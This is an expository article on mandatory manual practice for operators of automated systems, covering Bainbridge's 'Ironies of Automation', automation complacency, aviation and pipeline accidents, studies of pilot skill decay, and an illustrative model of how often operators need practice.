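# Required manual practice in automated work: aviation, process control and missile warning crews

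## Why automation weakens the people who must back it up

A manual practice requirement is a rule that operators must regularly do by hand, on the job or in a simulator, what a machine normally does. Airline pilots practise manual flying under such rules, and nuclear reactor operators must work certain plant controls themselves to stay qualified. The rules exist because automation has seldom removed people altogether. An autopilot flies the aircraft while two pilots sit at the controls. Sensors and software report a missile launch, and the warning crew on duty judges whether the attack is real. Everyone assumes that the people in reserve could do the work if the machine failed, but this becomes doubtful after some years without a failure.

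Automation may weaken both the skill and the attention of the people who must back it up. Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use. It can affect motor skill (moving the controls accurately) or cognitive skill (knowing the state of the system, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do next). Automation complacency occurs when an operator checks an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, usually because it has long worked well. A related problem, automation bias, occurs when the operator accepts a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence himself. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues write that wrong advice triggers automation bias, while a missing alert exposes complacency in an operator who was relying on it.

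Complacency and automation bias are not sharply distinct. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, noted that researchers had typically treated them separately, and offered a single model for both. They describe complacency as arising when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On that account, complacency seems to be more a way of rationing attention than laziness, so telling people to try harder is less likely to help.

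### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out most of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper mainly about process control (the running of industrial plants). She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient and tries to eliminate them. But designers also make errors, and these become a major source of operating problems. The designer can also automate only what he knows how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody may have planned to support. In practice, these tasks are to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to call someone more experienced or take over.

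An operator who takes over from automation needs motor skill to steady the process. Bainbridge described what happens when operators make a step change, such as moving a temperature from one level to another. An experienced operator makes very few control movements, and the process goes smoothly and quickly to the new level. With an inexperienced operator, it swings back and forth around the target. The expert's advantage, and the first thing lost through disuse, is what she called the refinements of "gain and timing", roughly how far to move a control and when. An operator with good gain and timing can make the right movement in advance, but one who has lost them must move the control, wait for the result and correct it. It is then hard to tell whether a strange reading means that the plant is faulty or that the last correction was clumsy, and the extra corrections add to the workload. Something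 has probably gone wrong with the process when an operator has to take over, so the job calls for more skill than usual and a lighter load.

Cognitive skill suffers in two ways, and practice affects each differently. The first concerns long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which operators use to work out what to try in an unfamiliar situation. People retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often; Bainbridge's example was a school subject that her readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. People also acquire it only by using it and seeing the results, so they mostly don't retain classroom theory taught without practical exercises. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The people watching the automated plants of 1983 had once run plants by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could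 not be expected to have. Those later operators would lack the skill because they had never acquired it, rather than because it had decayed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and who may never develop the expertise they would need to take over.

Automation also leaves operators less aware of what the process is doing now. Someone running a process by hand keeps a mental picture of its current state, which consists more of predictions and decisions already worked out than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over an automated plant doesn't have that time and acts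 on minimal information. Bainbridge did not say so, but it follows that operators cannot get this picture from past practice, however much they have had, though practice may teach them to build it faster.

Bainbridge thought these difficulties remain even when an operator only has to watch and call a supervisor if something looks wrong, because the supervisor will also be out of practice. People are also bad at watching. She cited laboratory studies of vigilance for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore do the basic watching, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarms stop working. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for the drift until it is too large to correct.

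Managers traditionally made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This matters for any rule that requires a task and then checks the record of it, because a complete record doesn't show that the operator was paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among people supervising AI agents, in which a user keeps reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details.

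Bainbridge's last objection to monitoring would apply even to an operator with perfect skill and unlimited patience. The owners of the plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, using more dimensions, more exact criteria and less time. So no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for making those decisions, it is hard to see why it would be adequate for vetting them. Bainbridge called this task impossible. Her argument assumes, as she stated but readers tend to forget, that the decisions can be fully specified and that the check must happen in real time. It is much weaker where the machine's task is ill-defined, or where the operator has some minutes and a separate source of evidence. Still, the general complaint has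 lasted. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that Green surveyed 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight those policies call for.

### Being unable to act and failing to notice

An operator who must take over from automation may notice a problem but lack the skill to handle it, or may have the skill but fail to notice the problem. Accidents include fairly clear examples of both failures.

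Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper published three years before Bainbridge's, described a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disengaged without any obvious sign. The aircraft was in a steep spiral before the crew acted, and it lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. The pilots could evidently still fly, but they had not been watching. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a landing gear light that had failed to come on. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft descended slowly into the ground on a clear night while an altitude alert sounded in the cockpit.

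A cruise ship accident shows the opposite problem, in which the operator noticed the fault promptly but could not act effectively. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), a retrospective by a former US accident investigator, describes how two senior officers gave the ship's automated navigation system unsuitable settings and then left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship's turns growing, switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators are generally told to do. His corrections made each swing larger than the last. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Strauch reads the case as an almost exact fulfilment of Bainbridge's prediction about oscillation. The resemblance is striking, but this is not clearly a case of skill decay. The investigators blamed the officers' settings and poor training in the navigation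 system, and nothing in the account shows that the mate had lost an ability he once had.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure may do nothing for the other. An hour of hand-flying may well maintain a pilot's manual skill, but separate evidence is needed to show whether it also makes the pilot check the airspeed during the next autopilot approach.

### Remedies and doubts

Bainbridge's proposals respect this division. For the failure to notice, she mostly proposed equipment. Alarms should monitor the system, with alarms on the alarms if necessary, and automatic systems should fail obviously. She was not very confident in this solution, because too many flashing red lights confuse people. She also considered the common suggestion of keeping operators alert by giving them more to detect. She rejected the version in which the computer fails more often, because operators would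 then stop trusting it. Distrust can also hurt performance. In one study she cited, operators did worse with computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" proposes manual practice as a remedy for lost skill. One possibility, she wrote, was to let the operator use "hands-on control for a short period in each shift". She plainly expected managers to dismiss the idea, because her next sentence says that if it is "laughable", the plant must provide simulator practice. Later regulations developed her suggestion into detailed rules.

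How realistic a simulator must be depends on the skill being taught. A very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of the process, but if the job requires fast, accurate reactions, the expense of a high-fidelity one is unavoidable. Still pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults that show in a steady reading, but faults that appear as changes over time need a simulator that moves. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge thought that if engineers cannot provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When failures develop somewhat more slowly, heavily practised manual responses can give operators more time.

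Her main doubt about simulators is that nobody can program one with an unknown fault. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave if the fault has never happened. Training should therefore teach general strategies, for instance by presenting trainees with unlikely events that the trainer knows about but they do not. Written procedures do not solve this problem, because they cannot cover everything and the operator is there to fill the gaps. She finds it odd to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

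She ended the paper's discussion of training with what she called "perhaps" the final irony, that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Operators get plenty of experience from ordinary work when alarms are frequent, but none when the plant hardly ever needs them. Employers have good reason to expect automation to reduce training instead. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) called it "a great myth" that automation reduces training needs and costs, including those for manual skills. Strauch points out that training earns no revenue, so companies have little economic reason to provide more than the regulator requires.

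Some operators choose manual control even when no rule requires it. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. Wiener and Curry noticed that many airline crew members regularly turned off the autopilot to keep up their flying skills.

### What rested on data in 1983

Very little of the argument rested on measurements of how skills decay. The step-change studies compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and, as she reports them, did not include people who had learned the skill and then stopped using it. To connect those studies to skill loss, she stated without a citation that physical skills deteriorate when they are not used. She supported the claim about retrieving knowledge with the example of a school examination rather than a study, and she gave no source for the sentence about logs.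 These claims are all plausible, and most readers will have some experience that agrees with them, but a regulator cannot use them to decide whether pilots need practice every week or every year.

Wiener and Curry found no accident or incident in which anyone had cited lost flying proficiency as a contributing factor. They did have reports from people involved in training, who noticed a loss of proficiency in pilots who relied heavily on automatic equipment. The typical case was a copilot who left a highly automated wide-body jet to become captain of a simpler aircraft. One training manager wrote in a letter that good first officers with as little as eight or nine months on the L-1011 showed "inactivity or complacency" when they returned to the older 707, and that his airline had doubled their allotted en route training time. These reports are useful because they come from people who were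 in a position to know, but the observations were uncontrolled, and the letter does not separate lost skill from poor attitude.

Her vigilance claim had firmer support, from Mackworth's 1950 research, but it still involved some extrapolation. According to Wiener and Curry, vigilance research dealt mainly with perceptual tasks such as detecting a light, whereas a pilot monitoring fuel has to combine speed, distance and consumption to notice a problem. They listed as an open question whether this more complex monitoring also gets worse with time on watch.

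Some of the studies Bainbridge cited suggest that automation can help with the cognitive side of the job while it is in use, whatever its effect on skill over the years. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply when the emergency was in the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think.

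### Later judgements

Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" by late 2016. He judged its insights prescient and the problems it described still unresolved. Bainbridge had cited no accidents, so he added some, including Air France 447. His best evidence on attention comes from three landing accidents over roughly thirty years, in New York, Amsterdam and San Francisco, in which pilots left airspeed to an automatic throttle and did not notice that the speed was wrong. At Amsterdam in 2009, the crew had selected 144 knots and the aircraft slowed to 107. Strauch introduces these accidents as examples of degraded skill, but they seem to be failures of attention. However, the airline in the San Francisco accident had told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

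His pipeline case is a better example of lost or missing cognitive skill. When an oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms reached the control room almost immediately. The operators mistook them for signs of a harmless gap in the flow for more than 17 hours, and they restarted the pumps twice, which pushed more oil through the break. The supervisors they called in agreed with the misdiagnosis, much as Bainbridge had warned. The operators had trained on a simulator, but according to the investigators, the training had become routine and did not prepare them for the situation they faced.

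A weakness of this method is that a reviewer looking for accidents that match a prediction will find some, but won't count the accidents that automation prevented. Strauch acknowledges that flying has become safer. The United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year around 1983, and when he wrote, its most recent fatal commercial jet accident was the one in San Francisco in 2013. He credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight and better training. Automation may therefore have made flying much safer while making pilots less able to take over from it. The case for manual practice depends only on that loss of ability and some estimate of how often pilots have to take over.

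Others reached similar conclusions by reflection and case study. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looks at three domains that depend heavily on technology and concludes that greater dependence calls for more "well-practised people" as the last line of defence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the point to the oversight of AI systems, which it says requires deliberate investment in training overseers and maintaining their abilities over the long term.

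Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, identify an assumption that Bainbridge left implicit. This is the substitution principle, which holds that a machine can replace a person in one part of a system without changing the rest, and it fails where the parts interact. Applying Bainbridge's method to the remedies, they argue that training and procedures often try to make people behave as uniformly as machines, although systems keep working largely because people vary what they do to cover gaps that nobody foresaw. Their argument is theoretical, with illustrations but no measurements. Still, a manual practice requirement is both training and procedure, and one that drills a fixed exercise could make people good at that exercise without preparing them for unforeseen problems.

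None of this literature establishes how much manual practice operators need, or how often. In 1980, Wiener and Curry asked how quickly manual skills deteriorate, whether periodic practice can prevent it, and how often that practice would be needed. In 2017, Strauch found no industry-wide or regulatory standard for how much operators should work by hand, and was still calling for research into how they could keep their manual and cognitive skills while using the automation.

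## How unused skills decay and how often they need practice

Wiener and Curry asked in 1980 how quickly manual skills deteriorate, and an earlier laboratory study had already provided part of the answer. In the study, reported in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (1971), Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after four months. Participants had forgotten enough of the procedures (separate steps that must come in the right order) to make a practical difference. They had kept most of their ability to control the aircraft, and although some of the losses in control were statistically significant, none was large enough to matter in operation.

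Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) conclude from this result, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, that pilots should learn motor skills thoroughly and then practise them occasionally, but that cognitive skills need more frequent practice however well the pilot first learned them. They see the same reasoning in the American rules. A pilot can fly under visual rules with no passengers after almost two years without flying, but the limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thought.

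### Results pooled from many experiments

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from about fifty articles. Each result compared people's performance just after training with their performance after a period without practice. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. A d of −1 means the average fell by one standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more in either direction is large.

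| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change in skill (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

These averages don't make a believable forgetting curve, because they imply that people lose a great deal of skill in the second week and recover more than half of it by the second or third month without practising. More likely, the averages follow this pattern because each row contains different experiments on different tasks. Half of the results come from the first week and only three from beyond a year, and 88% of the data came from laboratories. Arthur and colleagues found a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and the change in skill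 across the eight rows, so longer gaps went with greater losses overall. They had also hoped to fit a curve, but the data were too skewed for the statistical methods they needed.

They also wrote that after more than a year the average participant performed at less than 92% of the earlier level, but this seems to be a slip. They were working from a d of −1.4, the figure in their summary (their table has −1.27). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.4 puts the average person after the gap below about 92% of the scores that people got just after training. That is a big loss, but an employer can't tell from it how many decisions in a hundred the person would now get wrong, because this depends on how widely the scores were spread.

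Arthur and colleagues found that skill fell by 0.75 standard deviations in physical tasks and 1.15 in cognitive tasks, averaged over all the gaps in practice. Some researchers had predicted the opposite, because people can rehearse a cognitive task in their heads while they are away from it. But Arthur and colleagues counted rehearsal as practice and left out any study in which people did it, so their result applies to cognitive skills that people have stopped both using and thinking about.

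One explanation for why motor skill lasts longer, which Arthur and colleagues take from earlier reviews, is that a continuous task such as steering involves constant repetition. Someone who keeps an aircraft level for ten minutes makes the same kind of correction many times, but may run through a checklist only once in that time. By the end of training he has practised steering well past the point of competence, which psychologists call overlearning, and overlearned skills last longer. A continuous task may also form a more coherent whole in memory than a list of separate steps. The difference could also come from scoring, because a missed step counts as an error, whereas slightly rougher steering may hardly affect the score.

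Arthur and colleagues found that people lost less skill on fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, than on open-ended tasks, such as steering (0.71 standard deviations against 1.04). Mengelkoch and most earlier researchers had found the opposite. Arthur and colleagues suspected that the mix of tasks explained their result, because their open-ended group also included problem solving, and 85 of its 120 results came from cognitive tasks. If they were right, how much thinking a task requires matters more than whether it has a fixed order.

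Skill fell by 1.00 standard deviations when researchers measured accuracy but by only 0.32 when they measured speed, so an operator who is still quick may well have become less accurate. Skill also fell by 0.94 standard deviations when the retest took place in the same setting as the training and by 2.07 when the setting was different, although the 2.07 figure is based on only four results. If that figure is roughly right, employers who test operators in the training room will overestimate how well those operators would perform elsewhere.

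### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

In those experiments people stopped practising altogether. Airline pilots keep flying, but automation does much of the work. They can occasionally switch some of it off, and they are supposed to monitor the rest. Casner and colleagues asked whether this is enough to preserve the skills that the automation has taken over.

The researchers recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines for about five hours each in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, including 623 in the past year, and had spent nearly three quarters of their flying time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which navigates along a route the crew enters beforehand. Each flew with a copilot who carried out tasks on request but offered no advice. The researchers used Memphis airport, where most of the pilots had never flown,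 so that familiarity wouldn't help them.

The researchers tested the pilots' motor skill in three conditions. In one, the autopilot flew the aircraft. In another, the pilot flew by hand but kept the automatic throttle and the flight director, a cockpit display that shows which control inputs to make. In the most demanding condition, the pilot did raw-data flying, which means flying by hand from the basic instruments with the autopilot and flight director off. All 16 pilots had practised raw-data flying a great deal in their early training, but only two still did it at least sometimes. Eleven at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on.

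The researchers counted an error when the aircraft strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went as far off course as the instrument could show. During the arrival, pilots missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on, 11 when they followed the flight director, and 7 on raw data. In the same order, they missed 1, 5 and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes. None of these differences was statistically significant, and pilots who had practised recently did no better than the others. The researchers thought pilots might have missed the most speeds with the flight director because they did not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves without the autopilot. Pilots made few deviations on the approach to landing, and when they strayed from the landing path they noticed quickly and broke off the approach.

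The pilots had more difficulty with the missed approach, a busy few minutes in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. In one hand-flown condition they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. According to the paper's text, the worse result came from flying with the flight director, but its table appears to list that result under raw data. Either way, the pilots' motor skills looked adequate on a quiet arrival but were less reliable under pressure.

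Casner and colleagues then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had trained with beacons, but none had kept in practice. The researchers scored them on eight tasks.

| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
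| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on approach | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after the missed approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. Nearly all the others tuned the beacon and reached it, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But they failed to check the chart from time to time, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then never descended to it. Four did not set the final approach course and flew two nautical miles or more to the side of the point where they should have abandoned the landing. The flight management computer normally keeps track of the aircraft's position and what comes next, and it also shows the crew a map.

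For the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults, including an altimeter that lagged and a heading indicator that read wrong. In both of these cases, other instruments in the cockpit showed the correct value. Almost every pilot remarked that something was odd, but only 11 of the 16 visibly checked another altimeter, and only 10 visibly checked another heading indicator. Twelve pilots followed the bad altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off altitude, and six followed the bad heading indicator.

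The remaining fault was a blockage that made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Of the 16 pilots, 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, a sign that the aircraft was almost too slow for its wings to hold it up. Eight pilots had two warnings at most before they solved the problem, and the other eight had between 4 and 13. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added thrust. Fifteen diagnosed the fault correctly, so part of the difficulty was in acting on the diagnosis or reaching it soon enough.

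Seven of the pilots said that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training, the training and checking that licensed operators must repeat at set intervals. They did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures and so teach pilots little about unfamiliar ones. With seven pilots in one group and nine in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result is still some evidence that including the topic in the training syllabus is not enough.

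About every two minutes during ordinary flying, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time. When they flew by hand, this fell to 12% with the flight director and 7% with raw data. Mind-wandering was correlated with navigation errors (0.56) and the number of stall warnings (0.76), but had no clear connection with hand-flying errors.

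A lack of mental rehearsal may explain this. A pilot who works out for himself where the aircraft should turn next is practising navigation even while the computer does it, but one whose mind wanders is not. Casner and colleagues favour this explanation, but their correlations come from 16 people and would look much the same if weaker navigators found it harder to concentrate.

A more basic limitation is that nobody tested these pilots before they came to depend on automation, and there was no comparison group who still flew without it. Casner and colleagues saw few serious errors in hand-flying and many in navigation, and inferred that hand-flying skill had survived and navigation skill had decayed. Some of the pilots might never have been good at the navigation tasks, though that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since all of them had trained on beacons and flown professionally for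 years.

### Where hand-flying had slipped

Other researchers have been less reassuring about motor skill. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes an experiment in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their performance on all five was below the level required for the American airline transport pilot certificate. According to the Foundation, some airlines have added simulator sessions to strengthen these skills.

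*The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010) compared how well airline pilots handled the aircraft with how much they had flown recently. Casner and colleagues described the pilots' weaknesses in that study as "rustiness" with few operationally significant errors, and thought their own results agreed.

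Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested a much larger sample. They asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a raw-data approach by hand, following the radio beams that guide an aircraft down to the runway. The pilots formed four equal groups: captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they have few chances to land by hand, whatever their total hours. The groups' average deviations from the beams differed significantly, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

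These results conflict with Casner's less than they seem to. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the aircraft's average deviation, while Casner and colleagues counted only deviations beyond a fixed limit. A pilot whose average deviation had doubled might never deviate by as much as 300 feet or 10 knots, so he would look much worse on the first measure and unchanged on the second. The certificate standard in the Flight Safety Foundation's article is a third measure, and pilots can fall short of it without endangering the aircraft.

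Casner's pilots all flew the same automated type of aircraft, and only two of the 16 ever practised on raw data. With so little variation, an analysis of recent practice had hardly any chance of finding an effect. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared long-haul and short-haul pilots, who were bound to differ in practice, and had enough of them to detect moderate differences. But the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as age or fatigue, and fleet is only an indirect measure of how much each pilot has practised.

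Airline pilots who rarely fly by hand probably become less precise, but most remain good enough in undemanding conditions. Casner and colleagues recommended more raw-data practice. Most pilots in their study flew by hand only with the flight director on, which they thought probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. They also warned that their findings depended on thorough early training, which future pilots may not get.

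### How quickly motor skill goes, and how quickly it returns

None of these airline studies followed the same people over time, which would be hard because working pilots cannot stop flying for six months for a study. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, used novices instead. At Delft University of Technology, they trained 38 people, nearly all students, to keep a simulated airliner level with a sidestick while a computer disturbed its pitch (nose up or down) and roll (wings tilting left or right). The task was difficult because the simulated aircraft was close to a stall and somewhat unstable. Training took four days, with 25 runs of 90 seconds each day.

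The researchers divided the trainees into three matched groups. The first had no practice for six months and was then tested. The second was tested at three and six months, and the third at two, four and six months. The intermediate tests had only five runs, to limit how much the trainees would learn from them.

By the end of training, the average error was about 1.3 degrees in pitch and 1.8 in roll. At each group's first test after the break, it was higher by an average of 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 in roll, which was still far better than untrained performance. The loss did not differ significantly between the people who had been away for two, three and six months. This surprised Wijlens and colleagues, who had expected people to keep the skill well at first and then lose it faster and faster, as in two earlier experiments with flying tasks. Their results suggested that most of the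 loss comes early and then levels off.

Roll control declined more than pitch control, probably because people had learned it less thoroughly. They had reached a steady level in pitch sooner, so they had spent more of the training practising something they could already do. This agrees with the older finding that overlearning protects a skill. Both groups that had clearly got worse by the six-month test relearned the task faster than they had first learned it.

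After two months away, five refresher runs, or seven and a half minutes of flying, brought people back to their end-of-training standard, but after three months five runs were not enough. Wijlens and colleagues took this as a hint that short, frequent refreshers work better than long, rare ones. The evidence is weak, because the two groups had only 12 and 13 people, and at six months the group that had practised once in the meantime did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the group that had not practised at all. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, a master's thesis by Wijlens (2019), first reported the same experiment, so the two publications amount to one piece of evidence. The students also had only two and a half hours of practice, which gave them much less experience to draw on than a pilot with thousands of hours.

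### Judgement and decisions

Cognitive skill doesn't always decay quickly either. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, trained 192 people to command a carrier battle group in a naval warfare simulation, then brought them back after eight weeks without practice. Everyone had the same initial training sessions, spread over either one week or two. Those who had trained over two weeks showed no decay. Those who had trained in one week did worse on their return, but the difference was small and disappeared once they started practising again.

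It also made no difference when the trainees faced a mission they had never seen before, but watching videos did help. During the eight weeks, some trainees had to watch short videos of good and bad play, with a commentary explaining the consequences, while others could watch them at home if they liked. People who watched did no better on the familiar mission, but did better on the new one by about 0.4 standard deviations. Seeing other people's mistakes seems to have helped them adapt, even though they had not touched the controls. Although the researchers had offered cash bonuses for the best scores on returning, only 22 of the 76 volunteers watched any of the videos. Employers who make practice optional should probably expect similarly low participation.

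These trainees were out of practice because the experimenters sent them away. A study of colonoscopy is closer to the situation of people who work with a machine every day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination. After its introduction, doctors used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after.

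The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Before the doctors began using AI, the share was 28.4% (226 of 795). Afterwards, it was 22.4% (145 of 648) when they worked without the AI. The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

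This is worrying because a missed adenoma can matter a great deal to the patient, and nobody would notice the decline from a single examination. But the study was observational and did not follow similar centres without AI over the same months, so other changes that winter could have contributed. The doctors were certainly busier, and people in a hurry find fewer polyps. The centres did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI. Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3% in the later period, also below the 28.4% that doctors achieved without it in the earlier period. Since the AI is supposed to raise detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

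Even if the AI did cause the decline, ordinary skill decay seems an unlikely explanation. Doctors who had done thousands of examinations would have had to lose much of their skill within three months, while still examining patients without AI on many days. They more plausibly got used to the screen's prompts and searched less carefully without them. That would be a change of attention, like the wandering thoughts of Casner's pilots, and it might reverse quickly. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by asking doctors to search recorded examinations as carefully as possible and comparing the results with those of colleagues who had never used the AI.

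### Choosing an interval

MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, mentions military tasks that soldiers may never perform outside training during their careers. Deciding how often they should practise these tasks requires at least an assumption about how quickly the skills fade without practice.

Suppose that an operator has to judge whether sensor records show a real event or a false alarm. The numbers in this example are invented. He gets 95% right at the end of training and 70% right after four months without practice. The simplest assumption is that accuracy falls by the same fraction every month, which gives an exponential curve:

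P(t) = P₀ · exp(−kt)

Here P(t) is accuracy after t months without practice, P₀ is accuracy at the end of training, and k is the rate of decay. The two measurements fix k:

k = ln(0.95 / 0.70) / 4 ≈ 0.076 per month

If the employer wants accuracy to stay above 80%, the operator needs practice before

t = ln(0.95 / 0.80) / 0.076 ≈ 2.3 months

If he were checked every six months, his accuracy would be about 60% by the time of the check. The check would show that he needed practice, but about three and a half months after he had fallen below the standard.

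Many curves besides the exponential pass through the same two points. Another common choice is a power law, in which people lose a smaller and smaller fraction each month. One version is P(t) = P₀ · (1 + t)^(−b), and the same measurements give b ≈ 0.19. A third is an exponential decline towards a floor. If real events and false alarms are equally common in the test, guessing gives the right answer half the time, so accuracy should not fall much below 50%.

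| Months without practice | Exponential | Power law | Exponential with a 50% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 88% | 83% | 87% |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 6 | 60% | 66% | 63% |
| 12 | 38% | 58% | 54% |

The example sets both curves to the same accuracy at four months. Before that, the power law falls faster, dropping below 80% after about a month and a half, compared with 2.3 months for the exponential. After four months, the power law flattens out, while the plain exponential keeps falling to 38% after a year, which can't be right for this task because it is worse than guessing. An employer who chose the exponential for convenience would therefore schedule practice too late and overestimate how much skill people lose after a year without it.

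The Delft results suggest that skill drops quickly at first and then levels off, at least for motor skill in novices, but the earlier experiments that Wijlens and colleagues cited suggest that the loss starts slowly and speeds up. If it does start slowly, the operator in the example would stay above 80% for longer than 2.4 months. Because researchers disagree about whether skill fades fastest early or late, a formula alone isn't enough to set a practice interval.

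The measurements are also uncertain. If the 70% came from a test with 50 sensor records, its standard error is about six percentage points. A true figure of 76% would lengthen the interval calculated from the exponential curve to 3.1 months, and 64% would shorten it to 1.7. The result describes an average operator, but people differ in how long they retain skills (ten Hove, 2022), which is an argument for fitting refresher training to the person. Scores at the end of training may be a weak guide to who needs it most. In the naval warfare experiment, their correlation with scores after eight weeks was only 0.27.

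Nor does k need to stay the same after every refresher. People relearn faster than they learn, and extra practice can make a skill more durable, so someone who has had several refreshers may be able to wait longer for the next. But a refresher that is too short may not bring them back to 95%, as happened at Delft after three months.

To get real figures, an employer would have to test trained operators on their actual task after gaps of different lengths, before they can revise. Each gap needs a separate group, because taking a test gives some practice and would distort later results. Wijlens and colleagues recommended groups at least twice as large as their own, which means about 25 people each, and gaps ranging from a few hours to several years.

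## Whether manual practice makes people better monitors

Manual practice at the right interval would keep operators able to do the job by hand, but they would also have to notice when the machine had stopped doing it. Practice might help with this too, because someone who regularly does a task by hand might watch more closely when a machine does it.

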